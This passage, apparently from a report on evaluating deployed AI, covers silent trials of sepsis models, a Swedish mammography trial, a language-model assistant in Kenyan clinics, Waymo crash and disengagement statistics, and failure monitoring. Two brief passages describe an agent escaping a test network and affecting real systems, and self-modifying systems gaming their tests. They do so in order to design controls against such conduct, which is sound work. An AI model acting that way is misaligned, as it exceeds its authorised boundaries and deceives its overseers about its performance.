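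These hospitals were already using the new version, so its alerts may have affected the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and both orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. The alert could therefore make the patient more likely to meet that definition, and so be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed level after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

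### Silent trials

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, ran the second version silently before deciding whether to use it. The software stored the scores, but clinicians never saw them. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team matched the model's inputs to local record fields and retrained it on about 250,000 earlier encounters. The team then left the model unchanged while it scored every adult patient from March to August 2024.

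Matching the inputs is hard. At Mass General Brigham, the team had to take a blank oxygen field to mean that the patient was breathing room air. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a different model whose developers mapped the fields carefully and still found that live data differed from the stored data. Stored records can also make a warning look earlier than it would be. If a nurse draws blood at 10:00 and the laboratory returns the result at 11:15, a test that uses the 10:00 time gives the model the result 75 minutes before it would be available on the ward.

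Dutta and colleagues measured the warning time on 198,494 live encounters. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model detected 82.4% of sepsis cases. Half of its warnings came less than 3.4 hours before onset, and a quarter came less than an hour before.

The silent trial also showed how well the model worked for different groups of local patients. The model's overall AUC was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. To catch 69% of the sepsis cases in that group, the model would have had to flag 36% of the patients. A hospital that wants alerts mainly for admitted patients should base its plans on the figures for that group.

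A useful alert also has to come before a doctor suspects sepsis. Dutta and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.75, but it did not fall when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. An earlier study they cite tested the original version in a similar way, and the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

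Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed a silent run at three other hospitals in the Boston area. The model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one when judged by each patient's highest score. For patients with sepsis, this method counts only the eight hours before onset, so it ignores any earlier false alarms. When the researchers judged the scores hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

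Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later true ones. The hospitals in the study ran the model without local retraining, which may partly explain the poor result.

A low share of correct alerts can be tolerable if alerts are rare. *P-WIN deployment* describes a silent trial of a model in a children's intensive care unit. Only 4% of the model's alerts were correct, but it gave 0.21 alerts per patient per day, or about four a day in a unit with 20 patients. It flagged eight of the ten cardiac arrests that occurred.

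A silent trial cannot show whether staff would ignore, misread or act on a model's output, because nobody sees it. At the threshold described above, the model at Mass General Brigham would have flagged about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, about 220 of them without sepsis. The stored scores would have been the same whether doctors examined each patient promptly or stopped paying attention to the alerts within a week. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly points out that a silent trial cannot show a reduction in workload, because staff are still doing all the work themselves.

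Silent trials are becoming more common. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running them in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is still no formal guidance on how to conduct these trials and that methods vary widely. When a silent trial is presented as successful, a hospital should therefore ask whether the researchers checked the data feed, timing and number of alerts, or only accuracy.

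### Limited release

The next step is to let a few people use the system under close supervision. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot in which a person approves the system's actions, the system has limited privileges, and staff have already tested a way to work without it. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, adds that the pilot should record why staff override the system and whether the system changes their decisions as intended. In a pilot of the maintenance assistant at one depot, a supervisor might discover a problem that past records and a silent trial would not have revealed, such as technicians reading its answers on phones that cut off the date of the procedure.

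*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of three months' use of a language-model assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians examined 1,469 records and found that the assistant had given harmful advice in 115 of them. Clinicians' final notes included 67 harmful recommendations from the assistant. In 118 records, clinicians using the assistant had fully removed a risk that was present in their first draft. Some might have done so without help, and the review had no comparison group to show how many, so subtracting the harms from the removed risks would not give the assistant's net effect.

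Comparing results before and after a release can also mislead. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's original model. They point out that staff who are more aware of sepsis may diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis in one year and 20 of them die. The next year it has the same numbers, but also diagnoses 50 patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14%, even though the alerts have saved nobody.

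### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial avoids this problem if researchers compare everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they receive a diagnosis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of such a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

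| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis, which also found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Screening may have missed them, or they may have grown quickly afterwards.

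The Swedish trial's main aim was to show that interval cancers did not become much more common when one radiologist read most of the mammograms. It was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable, and then have to rule out anything worse. This limit, called the margin, was 20%, so the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to lie below 1.20. An ordinary test for a difference doesn't suit this aim, because a small enough trial will usually fail to find a difference even when there is one.

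The ratio was $1.55/1.76 = 0.88$, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening therefore passed narrowly. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the observed 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

The margin is a judgement about acceptable harm. At the Swedish rates, 20% more interval cancers would mean one extra case for about every 2,800 women screened. A health service short of radiologists might be more willing than a well-staffed one to accept that risk in return for a 44% cut in reading time. Running a trial carelessly can also help a new method pass a non-inferiority test. If radiologists in the AI group had ignored the software and read everything twice, the two groups would have had similar results.

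The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, not from missing fewer that later caused symptoms. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers found at screening or afterwards, so for the AI group it is $6.4/(6.4+1.55) \approx 80.5\%$. With as many interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women, but the expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could help to settle this, because cancers that the AI found early should then be missing from the later counts.

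### A language model in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model improves results for patients. The trial took place in 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three-year diplomas provide most of the care. GPT-4o checked the officers' notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

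The researchers randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers, not the patients, to work with or without the assistant. An officer who switched between the two might have applied what they had learned from the assistant to patients in the comparison group. The disadvantage is that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each patient adds less information. The researchers therefore planned for 1.5 times as many patients.

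The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them up by telephone 3 and 14 days later. Physicians who did not know each patient's group judged whether treatment had failed, for instance because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assistant group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the assistant (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither comparison established a benefit. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics; one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the assistant group and 401 to the other.

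The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but its own best estimate was a smaller reduction of about 5 per 1,000 patients. The number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, is roughly

$$n = 1.5 \times \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For a fall from 2% to 1.5%, this gives about 32,000 patients in total, more than three times as many as the researchers enrolled.

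The assistant did improve the clinical notes. Reviewers who examined 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the assistant. They also rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases and partly in 57.3%. Reviewers thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 72% of cases. A silent trial would have measured the quality of the advice, but not how much of it the officers would follow.

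Independent reviewers attributed no serious harm to the assistant among 4,693 patients. By the zero-failure rule, this supports a claim of less than about one serious harm in 1,600 patients, or a somewhat weaker claim after accounting for the grouping of patients by officer. Agweyu and colleagues add that they had not set a non-inferiority margin for safety, so the lack of a difference between the groups does not show that the assistant is as safe as ordinary care.

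### Slow trials, changing products and new sites

How long a trial takes depends largely on the outcome it measures. The Swedish team published its main result almost five years after the first woman enrolled, and much of that time was unavoidable because interval cancers can take two years to appear. The Kenyan trial enrolled all its patients in 12 weeks and followed each for 14 days. Researchers can report early outcomes while they wait for later ones, as the Swedish team did with a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes that analysis as evidence that cancer detection had not declined.

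Randomised trials are also expensive. *AI as an intervention* suggests first running a silent trial that measures an early outcome related to the one that matters, to help developers choose which systems to put through a full trial. But early outcomes can be a poor guide. In Kenya, better notes did not lead to a detectable fall in treatment failures.

Products change while trials are under way. The Swedish trial used Transpara version 1.7, and the software's maker has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The comparison provides reasonable evidence, without repeating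 a five-year trial, that the update did not make the software worse at finding cancer. But it doesn't measure how radiologists respond to the new scores, and a large change in how staff use a system would call for a new trial.

Language models change so quickly that GPT-4o was already well behind the best models when the Kenyan results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a benchmark for that moment. A newer model might give better advice, but the trial also measured how often officers followed advice, which an upgrade alone may not change. Hospitals don't always update quickly. Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study criticised it. Hospitals that switch can run the new version silently alongside the old one and compare the two on the same patients.

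Whether a result holds at another site depends on what produced it. The 44% cut in reading workload came from dropping the second reading of most mammograms, so countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram should not expect the same saving. Penda Health's clinics are urban and private, with regular audits of care. The assistant might help more in clinics with weaker supervision, or it might fail where staff seldom keep electronic notes. The estimated effect favoured the assistant at 14 of the 16 clinics, which is encouraging, but all 16 belong to the same network.

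A hospital can check part of this by running the system without showing staff its alerts, then comparing its accuracy and number of alerts with those in the trial. To estimate within 10 percentage points what share of sepsis cases the system catches, the hospital needs about 90 cases, which would take three months to collect at one case a day.

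## Service records and incident reports

The Kenyan trial covered 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the assistant, so a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not have occurred among them. Such harms tend to appear only after release, when many more people use the system. Organisations learn about them from service records, which log failures and the amount of use, and from incident reports, which describe single failures in detail. Engineers call the amount of use "exposure" and may measure it in miles, patients, task-hours or tool calls.

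### Failure counts and failure rates

Suppose one depot reports that the maintenance assistant gave 12 superseded procedures in a year, across 60,000 queries, and another reports 3 across 5,000 queries. The second depot has the worse problem even though it reported a quarter as many, because its rate is 0.6 per 1,000 queries and the first depot's is 0.2.

Incident reports rarely include data on how much a system was used. The 266 events that the Macquarie researchers analysed show how AI medical devices go wrong, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how often clinicians used the devices. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives only to classify causes. They likewise consider a new registry of AI agent incidents useful for looking up similar cases but not for estimating how often agents fail. A rise in reports is also hard to interpret, because it may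 come from more failures, more use or more willingness to report.

An engineer can't tell from a failure rate what to repair. Twelve failures in 60,000 queries could have twelve causes or one. A single report that the search index had not changed since the new manuals arrived might be enough to find the fault.

An organisation can get both service records and incident reports from one log if it plans for this before release. Pan and colleagues want each record to link the failure to the exposure, the exact configuration of the system, the information and tools it used, any human intervention, the severity and the eventual repair. They know of no public collection of such records for AI agents in real use.

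### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Driverless cars have the best public service record of any high-risk AI system, largely because Waymo publishes its mileage. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. If $C$ is the number of vehicles in crashes and $M$ the number of miles, the reduction compared with human drivers is

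$$1-\frac{C_{\text{Waymo}}/M_{\text{Waymo}}}{C_{\text{human}}/M_{\text{human}}}.$$

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row means that Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. The count includes every injury crash, whoever caused it.

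A comparison of crash rates between Waymo's cars and human drivers depends on how closely their driving conditions match. Human drivers crash far more often per mile in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, so a national average would be a poor benchmark. Waymo uses crash records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It leaves out freeways, where it has few miles. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

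Waymo has to report every crash with an injury, while US regulators estimate that human drivers do not report 32% of theirs to the police. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the human injury rate by 0.68. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. The correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction and needs no such correction, which is a reason to believe that the injury result does not depend on the correction.

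Crash rates can also mislead when they count different things. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. Now suppose a driverless car travels 100 miles and then collides with somebody outside its fleet. The fleet has one crashed vehicle in 100 miles, the same rate as the human drivers. But if an analyst compared crashes for people with crashed vehicles for the fleet, the driverless car would look twice as dangerous. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both people and its fleet.

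Judging how severe each incident was takes the most work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, examined crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and described the results in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Until the rules changed in 2025, scraping a car's underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash. The researchers removed duplicates and other irrelevant records, then judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were bad enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police.

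Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The reduction was 68% for all police-reportable crashes and 81% for crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure. This is a useful check on Waymo's analysis, though it relies on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

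The institute could not do the same for other companies. Cruise's vehicles had 50 police-reportable crashes and Zoox's had 10, but neither company published its mileage, so there is no way to tell which had the higher crash rate.

An overall rate can also hide differences between kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's record, so a team looking for the next improvement would start with them.

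The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. This is the right comparison for judging how the service changes today's road safety, but it does not establish that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo has no mileage figures for such drivers. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with recent models driven by people. Injury claims were 90% lower for Waymo's cars, so newer vehicles alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

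### What the mileage can establish about deaths

By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. After a single death, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles. Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, just short of the first figure. At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough to detect a difference from the human rate.

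The figures for serious crashes include deaths, so they set a rough upper limit on Waymo's death rate. Waymo had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even if all three had been fatal, its death rate would be close to the national rate for human drivers. This comparison is approximate because the national rate also covers freeways and country roads, and because Waymo cannot classify a crash until it obtains the police report.

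A fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely but does not prove it, and the same limit applies to Bishop's proposal to count crashes. Waymo has also run its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. People had caused all of these crashes, so the test could not reveal fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

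### A reanalysis of 479 disengagements

Crash rates show how a system compares with something else, but an organisation also needs to know whether its own system is improving. A small, old set of California data on disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, shows how easy it is to misjudge this. Pan and colleagues used the same data to compare Waymo with Zoox. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) explains that the car may ask the driver to take over, or the driver may decide to.

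Pan and colleagues also tested whether each company's rate fell over the two years to November 2019, using all 479 disengagements at Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. The cars and software have changed too much since then for the results to describe current performance. For company $m$ in month $t$, the model is

$$N_{mt}\sim\text{Poisson}\!\left(e^{\alpha_m+\beta_m t}\,x_{mt}\right).$$

Here $N_{mt}$ is the number of disengagements and $x_{mt}$ is the mileage. Because the formula multiplies by the mileage, which statisticians call an offset, the rest of it describes a rate per mile, which stays the same if a company's driving and disengagements both double. The company's starting rate depends on $\alpha_m$, and $\beta_m$ is the trend. For example, a $\beta_m$ of −0.072 multiplies the rate by $e^{-0.072}\approx0.93$ each month, a fall of 7%.

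A Poisson model assumes that events occur independently, so the variance of a count equals its mean. Real disengagements tend to cluster. If a confusing set of roadworks causes four in one week, they are hardly four separate pieces of evidence about the software. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion, and Pan and colleagues measure it with

$$\phi=\frac{1}{\text{df}}\sum_t\frac{(N_t-\hat\mu_t)^2}{\hat\mu_t},$$

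where $\hat\mu_t$ is the count that the model expects and df is the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. Under the Poisson assumption, $\phi$ should be about 1. For Waymo it was 2.03, so its 224 disengagements carried about as much information as 110 independent ones. The remedy is to multiply the standard error of the trend by $\sqrt\phi$. The table shows the results, with 95% intervals that follow from the corrected errors.

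| Company | Disengagements | $\phi$ | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's estimated improvement was 2% a month. Before the correction for overdispersion, its standard error was 0.011, which put the edge of the interval almost exactly at no change. The corrected error is 0.016, so the data are consistent with a slight worsening as well as an improvement. Cruise's improvement is still clear after the correction because its events were barely overdispersed and its trend was steeper. Pony AI's is too, despite the largest correction of the four.

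Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's data justified further monitoring but not a claim of progress. Waymo's cars still had the lowest overall rate of the four, and a company can have a low rate without a clear trend.

The correction widens the error but does not explain the clusters. A company might have added new cars or sent its fleet to harder streets in some months, and a model based on company totals cannot separate these effects from changes in the software. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Jie Min and colleagues modelled each vehicle separately and also found improvement at some companies. Neither approach accounts for the role of the test driver. If a company told its drivers to intervene less readily, its rate would fall even if its software had not changed.

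The same model would work for the maintenance assistant, with queries in place of miles. The assistant's errors would probably be overdispersed too, because one outdated manual can cause a dozen wrong answers in a week.

### One car and the whole fleet

A power cut on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars performed well individually, crossing more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but their requests for human confirmation formed a backlog.

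Suppose cars ask for confirmation at one dark signal in 20. Then 7,000 crossings produce 350 requests. A team that can answer one a minute would easily cope if the requests arrived evenly over a day. If they all arrived within two hours, 230 would still be unanswered at the end, even though each car behaved exactly as it did in tests. The last car would wait nearly four hours for an answer.

Waymo has not published the actual number of requests, waiting times or number of blocked lanes, which an evaluator would need to judge the fleet's resilience. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet. When it paused the service, it told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

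The cars may also have lost contact with remote staff, the cause Axios stressed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith adds that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays grow faster than the staff shortage alone would explain. He offers these as speculation, but each explanation suggests a different test, such as cutting the network, sending unusable advice or flooding the queue with requests.

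Smith also questions whether stopping in a traffic lane is a safe fallback, since many cars that do so at once can trap one another. A fleet's resilience cannot be calculated from the reliability of each car, because one power cut affects every car and they all depend on the same people for help. In late 2024, a year before the outage, a US government advisory committee had recommended planning for such emergencies.

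None of this would appear in the crash rates unless a car hit something. A stalled car that delays an ambulance may contribute to a death without counting as a failure, so a fleet's service record should also include blocked lanes and long waits for help.

Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about regional power outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. California has since addressed the problem through regulation. According to Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can now close an area to driverless cars, and any already inside must leave. The rules also set standards for remote staff. An order to leave only works if the cars can still move, so it is more useful early in an emergency than after the streets have jammed.

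### The freeway restriction in California

Incident reports can show that a fault recurs without giving its rate, as they did for Waymo in 2026. In May, the company suspended freeway rides after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction. Its June recall report described more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Freeway rides resumed in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

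*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the problem recurred, citing a federal recall notice that lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Three more cars then entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

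On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driving on the state's freeways without a human driver. The DMV called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, even after restrictions and corrective measures in May, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every state, although the order applied only in California. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals.

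Nobody outside the company can calculate how often the cars made this mistake. The best measure of exposure would be the number of closures the cars encountered. Eleven incursions in 1,000 encounters would be a failure rate of about 1 in 90, and 11 in 100,000 about 1 in 9,000. The regulator still had good grounds to act, because the possible harm was severe, the same failure had recurred after a repair, and the reports described a specific situation that the department could put off limits.

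Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. That is relevant to its severity, but the outcome might have been different if a crew had been standing in the closed lane. The company's 82% reduction in injury crashes does not resolve the regulator's concern either, because the analysis behind that figure excludes freeways.

A company that applies to deploy driverless cars in California must declare their operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive, according to a letter from the state's utilities commission to Waymo (CPUC, 2026). The restriction narrows this domain, so Waymo could keep driving on ordinary streets while it worked on the freeway problem. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways.

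### Classifying failures at four levels

A report is more useful once someone has identified the kind of failure it describes. Pan and colleagues' four levels of failure each require different controls, and the table gives an example of each.

| Level | Example | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | A car does not recognise that cones have closed a lane | Validation, calibration, checks on sources and data |
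| Operational loop | An agent keeps retrying a failed step, or asks for help too late | Stopping rules, rollback, escalation to a person |
| Conduct of the agent | An agent that may only read maintenance records changes one | Minimal permissions, an independent gate that checks each action |
| Network and governance | Hundreds of cars ask one team for help at the same time | Changes to how the parts connect, limits that stop a problem spreading |

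The second and third levels are easy to confuse. An agent that ignores its own stopping rule has a fault in its operational loop. If it then does something its operators never authorised, its conduct has failed as well. Even a perfect stopping rule would not help if the operators had given the agent too much authority.

One incident can involve all four levels. In Pan and colleagues' example, an AI agent in a cybersecurity test finds an open route out of the test network, continues past the intended boundary and affects real systems, while weak oversight allows this to happen. Closing the route repairs the technical component, but the agent might still go past the next boundary it can cross, and the people running the test might still fail to notice.

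Classification also helps investigators avoid blaming whichever part is easiest to see. After the San Francisco outage, an engineer who studied one stalled car might have concluded that it requested confirmation too often. Pan and colleagues warn that the hub of any network built around one can become a single point of failure. The remote staff were the hub in San Francisco, and a larger team or a better queue could have helped as much as a change to the car.

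### From a report to a repair

Engineers use a process called FRACAS, which stands for failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, to make sure that each report leads to a repair and that someone checks the repair. For the maintenance assistant, it might run as follows:

1. A technician reports a superseded procedure, and the log adds the query, the document and the version of every component.
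2. An analyst classifies the failure and looks for its cause, which turns out to be an index that nobody rebuilt after the manuals changed.
3. The team rebuilds the index and adds an automatic rebuild whenever a manual changes.
4. Testers repeat the original query and similar ones.
5. The team compares the failure rate before and after the repair.

The last step, checking that the repair worked, takes longer than people expect. If the assistant used to fail at a rate of 0.2 per 1,000 queries and the repair did nothing, it would still have a 37% chance of handling the next 5,000 queries without a failure. That chance falls to 5% over about 15,000 queries.

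Waymo had eight freeway incidents in the 37 days to 6 November, or about one every four or five days. If its cars kept driving the same freeway distance each day and the incidents were independent, there would be a 22% chance of no incidents in the first week after a repair that did nothing, and about a 5% chance of none in the first two weeks. The incidents were probably not independent, since three cars entered the Burlingame closure together, so even two weeks without an incident would be weaker evidence that a repair had worked than these figures suggest.

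Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. The accounts disagree about whether it had done so before the Burlingame incident. Wilkins, citing the federal notice, puts the incident a few days after the update, while Potter dates it to 5 November. If the federal notice is right, the incident is direct evidence that the update was not enough, but if the cars entered the closure on 5 November, the incident can't be used to judge the update. An investigator can settle such questions only if each report records the software version in the car at the time.

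A repair can also reduce a failure rate by making the system meet the difficult situation less often. If the update kept cars away from closures, there would be fewer incursions per mile, but a car that did meet a closure might handle it no better than before. Reporting both incursions per mile and incursions per closure encountered would help distinguish better handling of closures from fewer encounters with them.

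Waiting for incident reports is too slow when an AI agent can cause harm in a single step. Pan and colleagues recommend an independent gate that checks each action before it takes effect and that the agent cannot switch off. The gate's response should match the risk, from extra logging, to asking a human to confirm the action, to isolating the system. The team can measure what share of unsafe actions the gate stopped in time and how many harmless ones it interrupted.

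### Watching for drift

A system can get worse even if nobody changes it, because of drift, which is a change over time in the inputs the system receives or in the right answers to them. For example, if a depot takes on a new type of engine, the maintenance assistant receives unfamiliar queries. If the manufacturer changes a procedure, the same query has a new right answer.

Pan and colleagues divide monitoring into checks on inputs and checks on outputs. An input check might compare this month's queries with those in the original test, and can raise an alarm before anything goes wrong. But inputs can change harmlessly, and input checks can't detect when the right answer to an old question changes. Output checks count events such as refusals to answer, corrections by users and incidents, weighted by severity. Every night, the team can also run sentinel cases, a fixed set of queries with known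 answers. Because the queries stay the same, a drop in performance means that something inside the system has changed.

Setting the alarm means weighing false alarms against delay. Suppose technicians normally override the assistant on 10 of 500 queries a day.

| Alarm when daily overrides reach | False alarms | Average delay if overrides rise to 13 a day | Average delay if they rise to 20 a day |
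|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | One in about 20 days | 4 days | 1 day |
| 20 | One in about 290 days | 23 days | 2 days |

The lower limit finds trouble quickly, but staff who receive a false alarm every few weeks may stop investigating. A sequential test makes a better compromise possible by adding up small excesses from day to day. A common version, the cumulative sum, keeps a running total

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k),$$

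where $x_t$ is the number of overrides on day $t$ and $k$ lies a little above the normal level. With $k=11.5$ and an alarm when the total reaches 15, the team would detect a rise to 13 overrides a day after about ten days on average. False alarms would be no more common than with the limit of 20.

The number of overrides depends on technicians noticing mistakes, and people check less as they come to trust a system. A falling override rate might therefore mean that the assistant has improved or that technicians have stopped checking its answers. Regularly checking a random sample of answers by hand, or measuring how often human reviewers catch planted errors, would help to distinguish the two.

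### When an update voids earlier evidence

A service record describes the system that produced it, so an update can make the record out of date. Pan and colleagues' rule is to retest whatever a change affects. Read strictly, this rule would leave a company that updates its software every month with never more than a month of evidence.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions of its software and hardware. The company combines the versions because splitting the record would leave too few miles to compare, and says recent versions drove most of the miles. It uses the combined record to check its process for approving releases, and evaluates each new version separately before release. The 82% is therefore best read as an average across the versions so far. Whether it predicts the next version's record depends on the approval process continuing to work.

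Records after release can quickly confirm some properties of a new version. If Waymo's fleet drives 5 million miles a week and each version lasts four weeks, each version covers 20 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 75 crashes with injuries, and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, would have about 13 or 14. The records would therefore reveal a version that was no better than human drivers long before the month ended. Crashes with serious injuries are too rare for this, since the usual rate would bring about 0.2 in that time. If an update doubled it to 0.4, the fleet would most likely still have none that month. For the most severe failures, a company that updates monthly has to rely on tests before release.

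How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on the change. If the maintenance assistant's developers replace the language model, they need to repeat both the laboratory tests and the experiments with technicians, because the new model may phrase its mistakes more persuasively. If they only enlarge the date of each procedure on the screen, the search results stay the same, and a short trial with technicians may be enough. They should still run the full set of automatic tests, because small changes sometimes have unexpected effects.

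An update made in response to a failure also needs new evidence. Waymo's record at 7,000 dark traffic signals in San Francisco comes from cars that could stop and ask for human confirmation. Cars that cross more decisively will send fewer requests, which should help the fleet, but they will also lose some of the human checks that may have prevented mistakes. Waymo would need new evidence on both the request queue and the crossings.

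Systems that change themselves make this much harder, because an agent that saves lessons from its work or retrains on its own results may have no fixed version to test. Pan and colleagues propose treating every change the system keeps as a repair, with a version number, an independent test and a comparison of failure rates before and after. They also want a person to confirm the important changes, because a system that scores higher after changing itself may only have exploited a weakness in the test.

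## Deciding whether a system is fit for its purpose

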